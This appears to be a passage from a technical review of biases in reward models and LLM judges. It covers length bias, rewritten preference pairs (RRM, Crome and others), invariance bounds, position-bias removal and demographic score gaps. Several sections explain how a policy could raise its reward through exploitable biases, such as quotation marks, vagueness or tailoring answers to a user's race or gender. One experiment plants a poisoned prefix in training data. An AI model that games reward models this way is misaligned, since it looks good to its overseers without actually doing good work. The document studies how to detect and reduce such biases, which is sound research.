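Even a perfect rewriter would not justify making a reward model invariant to an attribute that matters. Length is the hardest case, because a longer answer may contain padding or useful detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They assume that a judge's view of an answer depends on the sum of its *desirability* and its *information mass*. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the instruction).

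They had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions under different prompts, then had it compare these answers with its ordinary ones. Repeating the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised the win rate from 50% to 70%, though that gain can't be attributed to detail alone.

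These results show that the judge was not simply counting words, but they don't show that the extra detail was useful to people. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and a preference for detail may itself be a bias.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites more direct evidence from Bu and colleagues, who tried two ways of making reward models less dependent on answer length. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other gave length a separate output in the model. Both weakened the correlation between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy on preference pairs. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

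The paper also reports an experiment in which a small policy lost a fixed amount of reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty favors shorter answers instead of making the score independent of length, and the policy also became more confident, so the loss of useful content is only one possible explanation for the drop in accuracy.

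Whether the reward model should be invariant to length therefore depends on what the added text contains. The model should not reward a repeated paragraph, but it may be right to reward a relevant example. The instruction to the rewriter determines which of these changes the reward model learns to ignore, and an instruction like "Make this longer" leaves that choice to the rewriter.

### How much symmetry to impose

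If a symmetry holds only approximately, imposing it reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data won't remove. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* measures this error with the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into another. For example, if every answer in a dataset became ten words longer, the $W_1$ distance between the old and new length distributions would be ten.

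Let $\hat\theta_G$ be the weights from augmented training and $\theta_0$ the best possible weights for the original distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra loss from using $\hat\theta_G$ is at most

$$2\mathcal R_n(\bar L)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+2K\,\mathbb E_g W_1(X,gX).$$

The term $\mathcal R_n(\bar L)$ measures how well the augmented loss can fit random noise, and $K$ limits how fast the loss changes as an example changes. The first two terms normally shrink as the dataset grows, but the third doesn't depend on $n$. The theorem assumes independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and transformations that form a group.

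The earlier example of estimating a normal mean shows the trade-off. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 1, but a developer assumes the distribution is symmetric about zero. Adding a reflected copy of each observation makes the estimate exactly zero, with a squared error of 0.01 regardless of the number of observations. The ordinary sample mean has an expected squared error of $1/n$, so augmentation is better with fewer than 100 observations and worse with more. The distance between the distribution and its reflection is 0.2, or 0.1 on average over the two transformations (identity and reflection).

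This bound needs care when the purpose is to remove a bias, because it measures loss on the original distribution. If people chose the longer answer in 57% of pairs out of habit, a developer who adds length-reversed copies shifts the distribution on purpose. The Wasserstein distance does not distinguish this correction from any damage caused by poor rewriting. Applying the bound to text would also require a measure of distance between texts and a value of $K$ for a language model, and $K$ could be very large.

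Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, extend the analysis to networks that are equivariant by design, strictly or approximately. Their task is to forecast the next state of a deterministic system, such as a fluid. They assume a finite group of transformations that preserve the size of the input, such as rotations, and a loss that changes at a limited rate. Apart from multipliers and the terms that all the bounds share, the results are:

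| Model | Capacity to fit noise | Cost of imperfect symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, augmented data | $\mathcal R(\text{averaged loss})$ | $K(W_{\text{test}}+W_{\text{train}})$ |
| Strictly equivariant network | $\mathcal R(\text{symmetric weights})$ | $K\,W_{\text{test}}$ |
| Approximately equivariant network | $\mathcal R(\text{nearly symmetric weights})$ | $K\,W_{\text{test}}-e\lVert q\rVert_1+2\xi$ |

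$W_{\text{train}}$ and $W_{\text{test}}$ measure how far the transformations move the training and test data. The number $e$ is the trained network's largest departure from equivariance, and $\lVert q\rVert_1$ is the total weight on the training time steps. The bound for the approximately equivariant network also assumes that the trained network is at least as symmetric as the best one, and that the best one has a training loss of at most $\xi$.

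The strict network's bound is never larger than the bound for augmentation, because its capacity term is no larger and it has no penalty for asymmetric training data. Allowing some asymmetry subtracts $e\lVert q\rVert_1$ from the bound, but it also enlarges the set of possible weights, which can raise the capacity term. The best choice depends on which effect is larger. Wang and colleagues point out that these are only upper bounds, which can be arbitrarily loose. They also treat networks trained on uniformly augmented data as having no symmetry error, but the experiments described earlier found errors of several per cent.

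Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, ask how closely a model's symmetry should match that of the data. They allow the model to deviate from exact symmetry by up to $\varepsilon$ under each transformation. This tolerance adds $2\varepsilon$ to their bound on the gap between training and test error, but it lets the model fit a target that isn't quite symmetric.

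Suppose the short and long versions of an answer deserve scores of 1.0 and 1.1. An exactly invariant model does best by giving both 1.05, with a squared error of 0.0025. A model that may deviate from a common score by 0.05 can fit both perfectly. More tolerance than that only raises the $2\varepsilon$ term, so in this sense the best tolerance is never greater than the asymmetry of the target.

A model can also respect some transformations and ignore others. If $\lambda$ is the share of the group that it respects, the combined bound for a finite group with enough data contains the terms

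$$2\varepsilon+\max\{C\lambda^{1/d_G}-\varepsilon,\,0\}^2+\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}},$$

where $d_G$ is a measure of the group's dimension. Imposing more symmetry reduces the last term and raises the middle one. With $\varepsilon=0$, $d_G=1$ and the value 0.04 that Petrache and Trivedi use for both constants in an illustration, the best share is 83% with 100 examples, 33% with 10,000 and 13% with a million. As in the example of the normal mean, an imperfect symmetry is most useful when data are scarce.

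These percentages are not recommendations, because the constant $C$ covers the worst case over all data distributions and stays positive even when the data are perfectly symmetric. The proof also assumes that a smooth function of the input determines every label exactly, which isn't true of human preferences. The transformations need not form a group, but each must be invertible, which excludes a rewriter that shortens two different answers to the same text. Petrache and Trivedi add that their method doesn't control the bound for groups made up of many on/off switches, which are the natural way to describe a set of style features.

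The developer of a reward model has to decide how much of a length bonus to keep. In the earlier data, the longer answer wins 57% of the time and the fitted bonus is 0.28 points. Suppose 0.10 of those points reflect useful information. An exactly invariant model removes the whole bonus, as does augmentation with a length-reversed copy of every pair. Adding reversed copies of only 47% of the pairs leaves a bonus of 0.10. Augmentation can therefore impose part of an invariance, but the developer has to know the right amount, which can't be determined from the preference labels alone.

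*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes a way to test whether a correction has made the policy worse, and why. The developer applies different fractions of the correction, optimises a policy against each version of the reward, and measures the quality of the answers independently of the reward model. If some fraction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has removed information that the reward model needed.

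## Experiments that add rewritten preference pairs

In the earlier markdown example, a pair can change the bonus for markdown only if exactly one of its answers has markdown. Researchers have tested several ways of adding pairs to real training data. The effect of each on a reward model depends on which answers have the unwanted feature and which pairs remain after filtering.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

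Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method, RRM (for "robust reward model"), that pairs prompts with existing answers to other prompts instead of rewriting answers. For each prompt in a collection of about 700,000 preference pairs, they drew two other examples at random, which gave four off-topic answers. They labelled each of the prompt's own two answers as better than each off-topic one (eight pairs) and labelled the six pairs of off-topic answers as ties. A model can detect length or bold type from the answer alone, but it needs the prompt to judge whether the answer is on topic.

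Many of the 14 extra pairs made from each example would have been too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Together with the original pairs, these made 2.4 million training examples. The reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model, and took both answers as input together instead of scoring each one alone.

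Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test with a better and a worse answer to each of 2,985 prompts. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on subtle conversational questions ("Chat Hard") and from 78.54% to 83.90% on safety questions, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code.

Before filtering, the eight labelled pairs are balanced in style. The on-topic and off-topic answers come from the same pool, so markdown is as common among the winners as among the losers, and all four combinations of style occur. The filter removes this balance. Suppose the ordinary model scores on-topic answers 1.5 points higher and adds the 0.44-point markdown bonus from the earlier example. It gives the on-topic answer an 87% chance of winning if only that answer has markdown, 82% if both or neither have it, and 74% if only the off-topic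 answer has it. Only the 74% prediction differs from the label by 0.2 or more, so the filter keeps only pairs where the losing answer alone has markdown, and training on them penalises markdown.

The lengths in the real data fit this explanation. In the original pairs, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. In the augmented data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Adding evenly balanced pairs could not have produced this result. So RRM probably works partly by training the reward model to penalize whatever the ordinary model overvalued, which offsets the bias in the original pairs.

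The ties seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues trained policies on answers ranked by each reward model and compared them with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2, whose length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage of longer answers. This win rate was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model, 52.49% with RRM, and 51.73% with RRM trained without ties.

Liu and colleagues also planted a bias by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They retrained both reward models and used each to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which had been given the prefix at random. RRM picked answers with the prefix less often than the ordinary model did. Because the prefix had nothing to do with the quality of these answers, this test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a bias.

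### Changing the quality of an answer

A reward model learns about relevance from off-topic answers, but not about subtler qualities such as factual accuracy. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that differ in one such quality. Its developers had Gemini 2.0 Flash identify five qualities that matter, then rewrite answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, to make one quality better or worse. They paired each rewrite with its original and labelled the stronger of the two on that quality as better. They also placed pairs of answers under unrelated prompts and labelled them as ties. After filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size.

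A rewrite that changes only an answer's quality leaves its style the same, so the pair has no effect on a style bonus. In practice, improving an answer often lengthens it and worsening it often shortens it. The longer answer then wins in both kinds of pair, which would strengthen a length bias. The ties can counteract this because they include the same rewritten pairs, but they don't directly limit the bonus in a relevant answer.

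Crome's filter may also help explain why Crome reduces sensitivity to style even though the rewriter had no instructions about which style features to target. Like RRM's filter, it keeps pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. In those pairs, the worse answer is more likely to have the features that the ordinary model overvalues.

To test that sensitivity, Crome's developers rebuilt *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that alters RewardBench questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. The results below are averages over three training runs for reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B-IT and score each answer separately.

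| Training data | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.14% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% | 61.48% |
| RRM | 83.46% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% | 65.69% |
| Crome | 85.46% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% | 69.81% |

Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes mostly from safety questions, and it does worse than RRM on Chat Hard. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell slightly, from 74.60% with ordinary training to 74.00% with Crome. Crome's lead on RewardBench was larger for models that read both answers together, with Crome scoring 87.84% and RRM 82.54%.

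Crome's developers also varied the ties while keeping the quality pairs. Every version with ties did better than training on the quality pairs alone. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench average. The best reWordBench average came from ties in which the rewriter gives the rejected answer the preferred answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. This fits the earlier analysis of tie labels, since both answers in these ties are relevant and have the same content. All of these versions include the quality pairs, so they don't show what ties would achieve alone.

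When Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini as the rewriter, Crome's lead over RRM among models that read both answers fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench and roughly halved on RewardBench. Some of Crome's advantage therefore probably comes from information Gemini supplies about what makes an answer good, which RRM's training doesn't include.

The paper also proves, for an idealised model, that the error in learning the qualities that matter grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing one of these qualities doesn't change any spurious attribute, so it doesn't cover cases where improving an answer also makes it longer.

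When a reward model selects from more answers, it has more chances to pick a harmful one. On harmful prompts from the WildGuardTest benchmark, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of the best of 2 raised the attack success rate by 7.2 percentage points with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) and by 9.2 points with RRM (from 32.5% to 41.7%).

### Writing the bias into the rejected answer

A more direct approach is to choose an unwanted feature and add it only to rejected answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They first measured the biases on 100 questions per feature. They used GPT-4o to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. They followed RATE's double rewriting method so that both versions were rewrites.

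Reward models and language-model judges preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. They disagreed with the majority of three human annotators in 39.4% of cases, a rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues call *miscalibration*. The features correlated weakly and negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues built the training data from pairs in which neither answer had the feature, using GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

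| Feature | Preference for the feature | Miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three features combined rose slightly. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, and training against length, jargon and vagueness at once lowered it by about 0.9% on average.

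When the added pairs teach aversion to a feature, they can move reward models away from human preferences, as the results for sycophancy and structure show. Before fine-tuning, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Fine-tuning on the added pairs lowered both rates. The intervals are too wide to be sure that miscalibration rose, but the change is in the direction the four-pair analysis predicts.

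The human labels also have limits. Agreement among annotators ranged from about 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. The three annotators for vagueness, which showed the largest improvement, were authors of the paper.

This method requires the developer to know which features to target. He and colleagues automated that step by training a language model, the *explainer*, to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test a reason, a rewriter adds the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. Even after He and colleagues trained the explainer on the results of these tests, fewer than half of its proposed reasons passed.

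From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspect habits:

- padding;
- polished wording;
- repeating the user's details;
- adding neighbouring topics;
- sounding decisive;
- attaching numbers to uncertainty.

Using GPT-4o, He and colleagues then added these habits to rejected answers from the Skywork collection and checked the results. They fine-tuned three reward models on the new pairs. They also fine-tuned each model on the same number of ordinary preference pairs, which shows how much of any gain comes from more training alone.

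Across the three models, the ordinary pairs used as a control produced about 65% of the gain on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially attractive answers. For example, the reward model FsfairX's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8 with the targeted pairs and to 74.8 with ordinary pairs alone. On JudgeBiasBench, the test by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, ordinary pairs produced only about 30% of the gain, so the rewriting had a clearer effect there. Skywork-Reward-V2, initially the strongest of the three models, improved by only about one point on either test. On JudgeBench, which tests general ability, one model gained 1.7 points and the others lost 1.3 and 0.4.

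Some of the six habits can improve an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter adds an invented "80–90% confidence" to a forecast, which a reward model should not reward. But a model that learns to penalise all numerical statements of uncertainty would also score an answer lower for giving a well-founded error range.

### Comparing answers of equal length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to remove length as a clue to which answer is preferred. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They then had GPT-4o-mini make two kinds of rewrite, one that changes the length but keeps the content and one that changes the content but keeps the length.

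Kim and colleagues used the first kind to detect length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The rewriter condenses A to B's length, giving A′, and the model scores A′ against B. If the model now prefers B, they count a *preference flip*. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its rewrites cause flips. By this measure, 47% of the pairs were length-biased for their reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B.

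For training, they kept the rewritten pairs that had caused flips and labelled B as better than A′. They also added pairs of the second kind, in which the original answer is preferred to a worse version of the same length. The final dataset had 412,286 pairs.

Kim and colleagues discarded the human labels for the first kind of pair and replaced them with the reference model's preference at equal length. They assume that once the lengths match, this preference reflects content. But if condensing A removed something useful, the new label may be wrong. A trained classifier checked whether the rewrites had preserved what they should and passed about 99% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

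Both kinds of training pair compare answers of roughly equal length, so neither directly changes a length bonus that the model already has. A result from Kim and colleagues closely fits this prediction. They measured how often an existing reward model agreed with people who had chosen a much shorter answer. It agreed 24.9% of the time before fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and 24.8% afterward.

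Updating all of the model's weights raised agreement to 49.3%. Extensive training on pairs where length didn't help identify the preferred response may have overwritten the old length bonus, but the experiment doesn't test this. A model trained from OpenLLaMA-3B on only the new pairs reached 50.8%.

The fully fine-tuned model also scored close to chance (50%) on RewardBench. Its average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. It seems that the model stopped using response length and had little else to rely on.

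The policy results are more encouraging. Training a policy with the fully fine-tuned reward model instead of the original cut the average answer length by 45% and raised the length-controlled win rate against LLaMA-2-7B-chat from 18.97% to 37.18%. The ordinary win rate rose much less, from 28.45% to 32.55%. Short answers alone don't explain the length-controlled gain, because a policy trained with ODIN, a reward model with a separate output for length, wrote slightly shorter answers and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.19%. The new reward model had probably learned something useful that RewardBench didn't detect.

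### Requiring equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same rewrites. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each answer in HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with numerical ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. One reward model learned to predict the original rating for both versions, which is ordinary augmentation. Another learned to predict the rating of the original answer and was penalized for scoring the paraphrase differently.

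Let $r$ and $\tilde r$ be the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, and $t$ the rating. The loss for augmentation is

$$(r-t)^2+(\tilde r-t)^2=2\left(\frac{r+\tilde r}{2}-t\right)^2+\frac12(r-\tilde r)^2.$$

The last term shows that augmentation already penalises the invariance gap, but only with a coefficient of ½. The other loss was

$$(r-t)^2+\alpha(r-\tilde r)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much they sacrifice accuracy on the ratings to make the two scores equal.

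Wu and colleagues tested augmentation and the penalty on 28 transformations. Only paraphrasing appeared in the reward models' training. Each cell below gives results for ordinary training, augmentation and the penalty, in that order.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy before transformation | Drop after transformation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 93.0%, 90.5% | 15.3, 12.2, 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 67.5%, 66.4% | 16.6, 12.9, 8.7 |
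| Safety | 84.6%, 79.8%, 78.9% | 9.2, 7.2, 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 85.2%, 84.9% | 20.7, 18.2, 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the accuracy drop the most in every part, but it also lowered accuracy on the original questions the most. On safety questions, this loss was larger than the reduction in the drop, so accuracy after transformation fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. It rose in the other three parts.

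On Chat Hard, the penalty cut the average drop for transformations other than paraphrasing from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop for paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on reasoning questions the paraphrase drop rose from 4.9 to 5.5. The penalty may have made the scores less sensitive to changes in wording generally, without teaching the model precisely what a paraphrase preserves.

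### Whether the tests measure invariance

The four-pair analysis gives a different classification for each kind of added pair.

| Added pairs | Style combinations covered | What they teach |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic answer beats off-topic answer (RRM) | All four, but the filter favours pairs with the feature in the losing answer | A weaker correlation, with some aversion |
| Ties under unrelated prompts (RRM, Crome) | All four | Invariance for irrelevant answers |
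| Better version beats worse version (Crome) | Same style in both, if the rewrite has no side effects | Sensitivity to quality, and nothing directly about style |
| Feature added to the rejected answer | Feature only in the rejected answer | Aversion |
| Answers matched for length | Same length in both | Attention to other features, and nothing directly about length |
| Equal scores for an answer and its paraphrase | Each answer with its own rewrite | Approximate invariance to paraphrasing |

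The main results for the retrained models are accuracy, win rates or how often a model prefers one version. Each of these can miss an invariance gap that remains after retraining, and none gives its size.

Most reWordBench transformations apply to both answers in a pair, so accuracy on the benchmark can't be used to detect a bonus that both receive. Suppose putting quotation marks around an answer adds two points to its score. If both answers gain two points, their ranking and the measured accuracy stay the same, but a policy could still raise its reward by putting quotation marks around every answer. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations with little effect on accuracy still drastically changed the scores that existing reward models assigned.

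The preference rate used by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closer because it compares two versions of the same answer, but it records only which version scored higher. A reward model that always scores the vague version 0.01 points higher has a rate of 100%. A model that scores the vague version five points higher in 40% of cases and 0.01 points lower in the rest has a rate of only 40%, yet a policy can exploit it far more easily.

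Other tests can't distinguish a model that ignores an attribute from one that penalizes it. Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer, so a reward model that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. JudgeBiasBench always adds the attribute to the worse answer, so a model that penalizes the attribute scores higher than one that ignores it. This is also how He and colleagues constructed their training pairs, so any penalty their model learned from those pairs raises its score on the test.

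A study that already scores an answer and its rewrite could measure the gap between the two scores with little extra work. It could report the typical and largest gaps, with their signs, alongside the usual score difference between good and bad answers. These figures would show how much bias remains and whether the training overcorrected.

### When the same kind of model rewrites, filters and judges

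In these experiments, language models often wrote the rewrites, checked them and judged the results. He et al. used GPT-4o both to add the suspect habits to answers and to validate the rewrites. Wu et al. used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the paraphrases for training and testing, and to judge the final policies. Answers chosen with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those chosen by the ordinary one. Any bias in Llama towards its own wording could affect the training, the testing and the final judgements.

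A model that both writes and checks the rewrites can also miss unintended changes. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the lower-scoring answer is confused and mentions wings. The rewriter was supposed to make it answer directly before giving context, and it added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. He and colleagues present this as an effect of directness, but the rewrite also made the answer much more clearly correct. In a separate check of 50 pairs, GPT-5-mini scored its own rewrites of this kind above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar scores, but it comes from the same developer.

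When the rewritten answer always loses, the reward model may also learn to penalize the rewriter's style, as in the earlier example of a formal tone. This risk applies to the pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by He and colleagues, and to the equal-length pairs in which Kim and colleagues made the content worse. The risk is smaller for Crome, because its rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they worsen it.

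This concern is weaker for Bharadwaj and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of each test answer. A general penalty on its prose would have lowered both scores, so it could not explain the fall in preference for vagueness or jargon. The reward models may still have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular way of being vague, since the same model wrote the training and test rewrites. Vague answers written by people, or by the policy during training, would be a stronger test.

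## Scoring methods that guarantee equal scores

Retraining on rewritten pairs can't guarantee equal scores, so any guarantee has to come from how the model computes the score. This is possible when a program can carry out the transformation exactly, for example when the transformation swaps two answers or exchanges "he" and "she".

### Two answers in either order

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect it, but order can affect a model that reads both answers together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several such models on instruction-following benchmarks. One of them, RRM-7B (not the RRM of the previous section), scored 75.8 with the answers in one order and 29.6 in another. Training can reduce this effect, and *J4R* (2025) describes a method that trains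 a judge to reach the same verdict in both orders. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as described earlier, eliminates the effect.

Many developers instead use only the two verdicts and record a tie if they disagree. This rule is also invariant, but it discards the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the better answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. Averaging gives 65% and picks the better answer, whereas the tie rule picks neither.

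Soumik tested the tie rule on two benchmarks. The rule raised all five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, where a tie can be the correct verdict, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better. It made the judges equally invariant on both benchmarks, so invariance alone does not determine whether accuracy improves.

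A better prompt can reduce ties. Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs under the plain tie rule, but only 12.5% when Soumik also asked it to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria.

### Order invariance inside the network

Running a judge in every possible order is practical for two answers but not for twenty, which have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative called PINE, which changes how an existing language model processes its input without retraining it.

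Only two parts of a standard transformer depend on the order of the text. One is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. The other is the position encoding, which supplies the attention step with each token's place in the text. PINE changes both:

- Tokens in one answer can draw on every token in the other answers, wherever those stand in the prompt. Within an answer, the causal mask stays, so word order still counts.
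- When the network processes an answer, it treats that answer as the last in the list. It arranges the others by importance, with the most important closest.

The importance of answer $D_2$ to answer $D_1$ comes from attention scores computed without any position encoding:

$$I(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_1}\sum_{j\in D_2}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

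Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that the network compares to set how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and $d$ is their dimension. Wang and colleagues found that without the division by the length $|D_2|$, a length bias replaced the model's position bias.

The proof of invariance goes layer by layer. At the start, each token's representation depends only on the token itself. If the representations entering a layer don't depend on the order of the answers, then neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the result of the attention step. The layer's other operations treat each token separately, so its output doesn't depend on the order either. The proof requires the change in every attention head of every layer, because a single unmodified head could make the output depend on the order again.

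Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench. On its reasoning questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 87.8% of the time with the better answer first, 80.3% with it second, and 78.9% with a random order. PINE scored 87.6%. Its gain is probably nearer 3.5 points than the 8.7 points measured against the random order, because a random order should score roughly the average of the two fixed orders, about 84%. On the full benchmark, PINE's 77.4% almost equals the average of the fixed orders, 77.3%.

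For two answers, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run, so it saves little or no time over judging in both orders. It does save time on longer lists, taking about eight times as long as an ordinary run for 20 documents. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PINE scored 73.4% on the reasoning questions, compared with 69.0% for averaging over orders, but its lead on the full benchmark was only 0.8 points.

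*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) presents InvariRank, a newer design that needs only one pass to rank films or books for a recommendation system. It limits which parts of the input can influence each other and gives the candidates shared positions. In tests, reordering the candidates barely changed the rankings, and their quality remained competitive.

### The order of options in a scoring rubric

The order of the score options can matter even when a judge reads a single answer. A common prompt lists five possible scores with a description of each and asks the judge to choose one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested whether judges favour options in certain positions in the list.

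They ran each judge on ten orders of the five scores: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias should choose each position 20% of the time. Because the ten orders form a group, the average over them is exactly the same whichever of the ten is the starting order. It may change if the starting order is one of the other 110 possible orders.

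Xu and colleagues compared averaging with ten runs in the usual order, so that both methods used the same amount of computation. The table shows results for short stories that people had also rated. The last column gives the change in the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings.

| Judge | Chose first-listed score | Chose last-listed score | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
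| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | +0.075 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | +0.076 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | +0.070 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | +0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | −0.004 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing position bias improves agreement with people only when the bias is strong. Their results for news summaries fit this conclusion less well. Five of the six judges improved significantly, including GPT-OSS-120B, which was nearly unbiased, though it gained only 0.018.

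Averaging over ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit. Telling the judges to ignore the order hardly changed the strength of the bias.

The invariance covers only the order of the scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria moved one judge's average score on a criterion by as much as 0.80 points out of 5. A developer would also have to average over the orders of the criteria.

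Small biases can still affect best-of-N selection. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once by the averaged scores and once by the scores from the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because a judge that gives whole-number scores in a fixed order will often give two answers the same score.

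### Swapping the words for race or gender

The same kind of averaging works when a transformation changes the prompt as well as the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that mention a person's race or gender. Each prompt $x$ was paired with a counterpart $x'$ that differs only in the demographic words. In one pair, a white person and a Black person each ask how to save money over the long term.

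They first tested whether the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gives the same answer equal scores under both prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept those without demographic words, so that the scored text was identical.

| Score under one prompt minus score under the other | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Mean size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
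| Mean gap for answers to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean gap for answers to the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The mean gaps of about 0.24 add the same constant to every score under a given prompt, so they don't affect a policy trained only by comparing answers to the same prompt.

The last two rows show a preference that does affect training. Answers written for the white prompt gain more from that prompt than answers written for the Black prompt do. Half the difference between the rows, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, is the bonus an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. A policy can earn this bonus by tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

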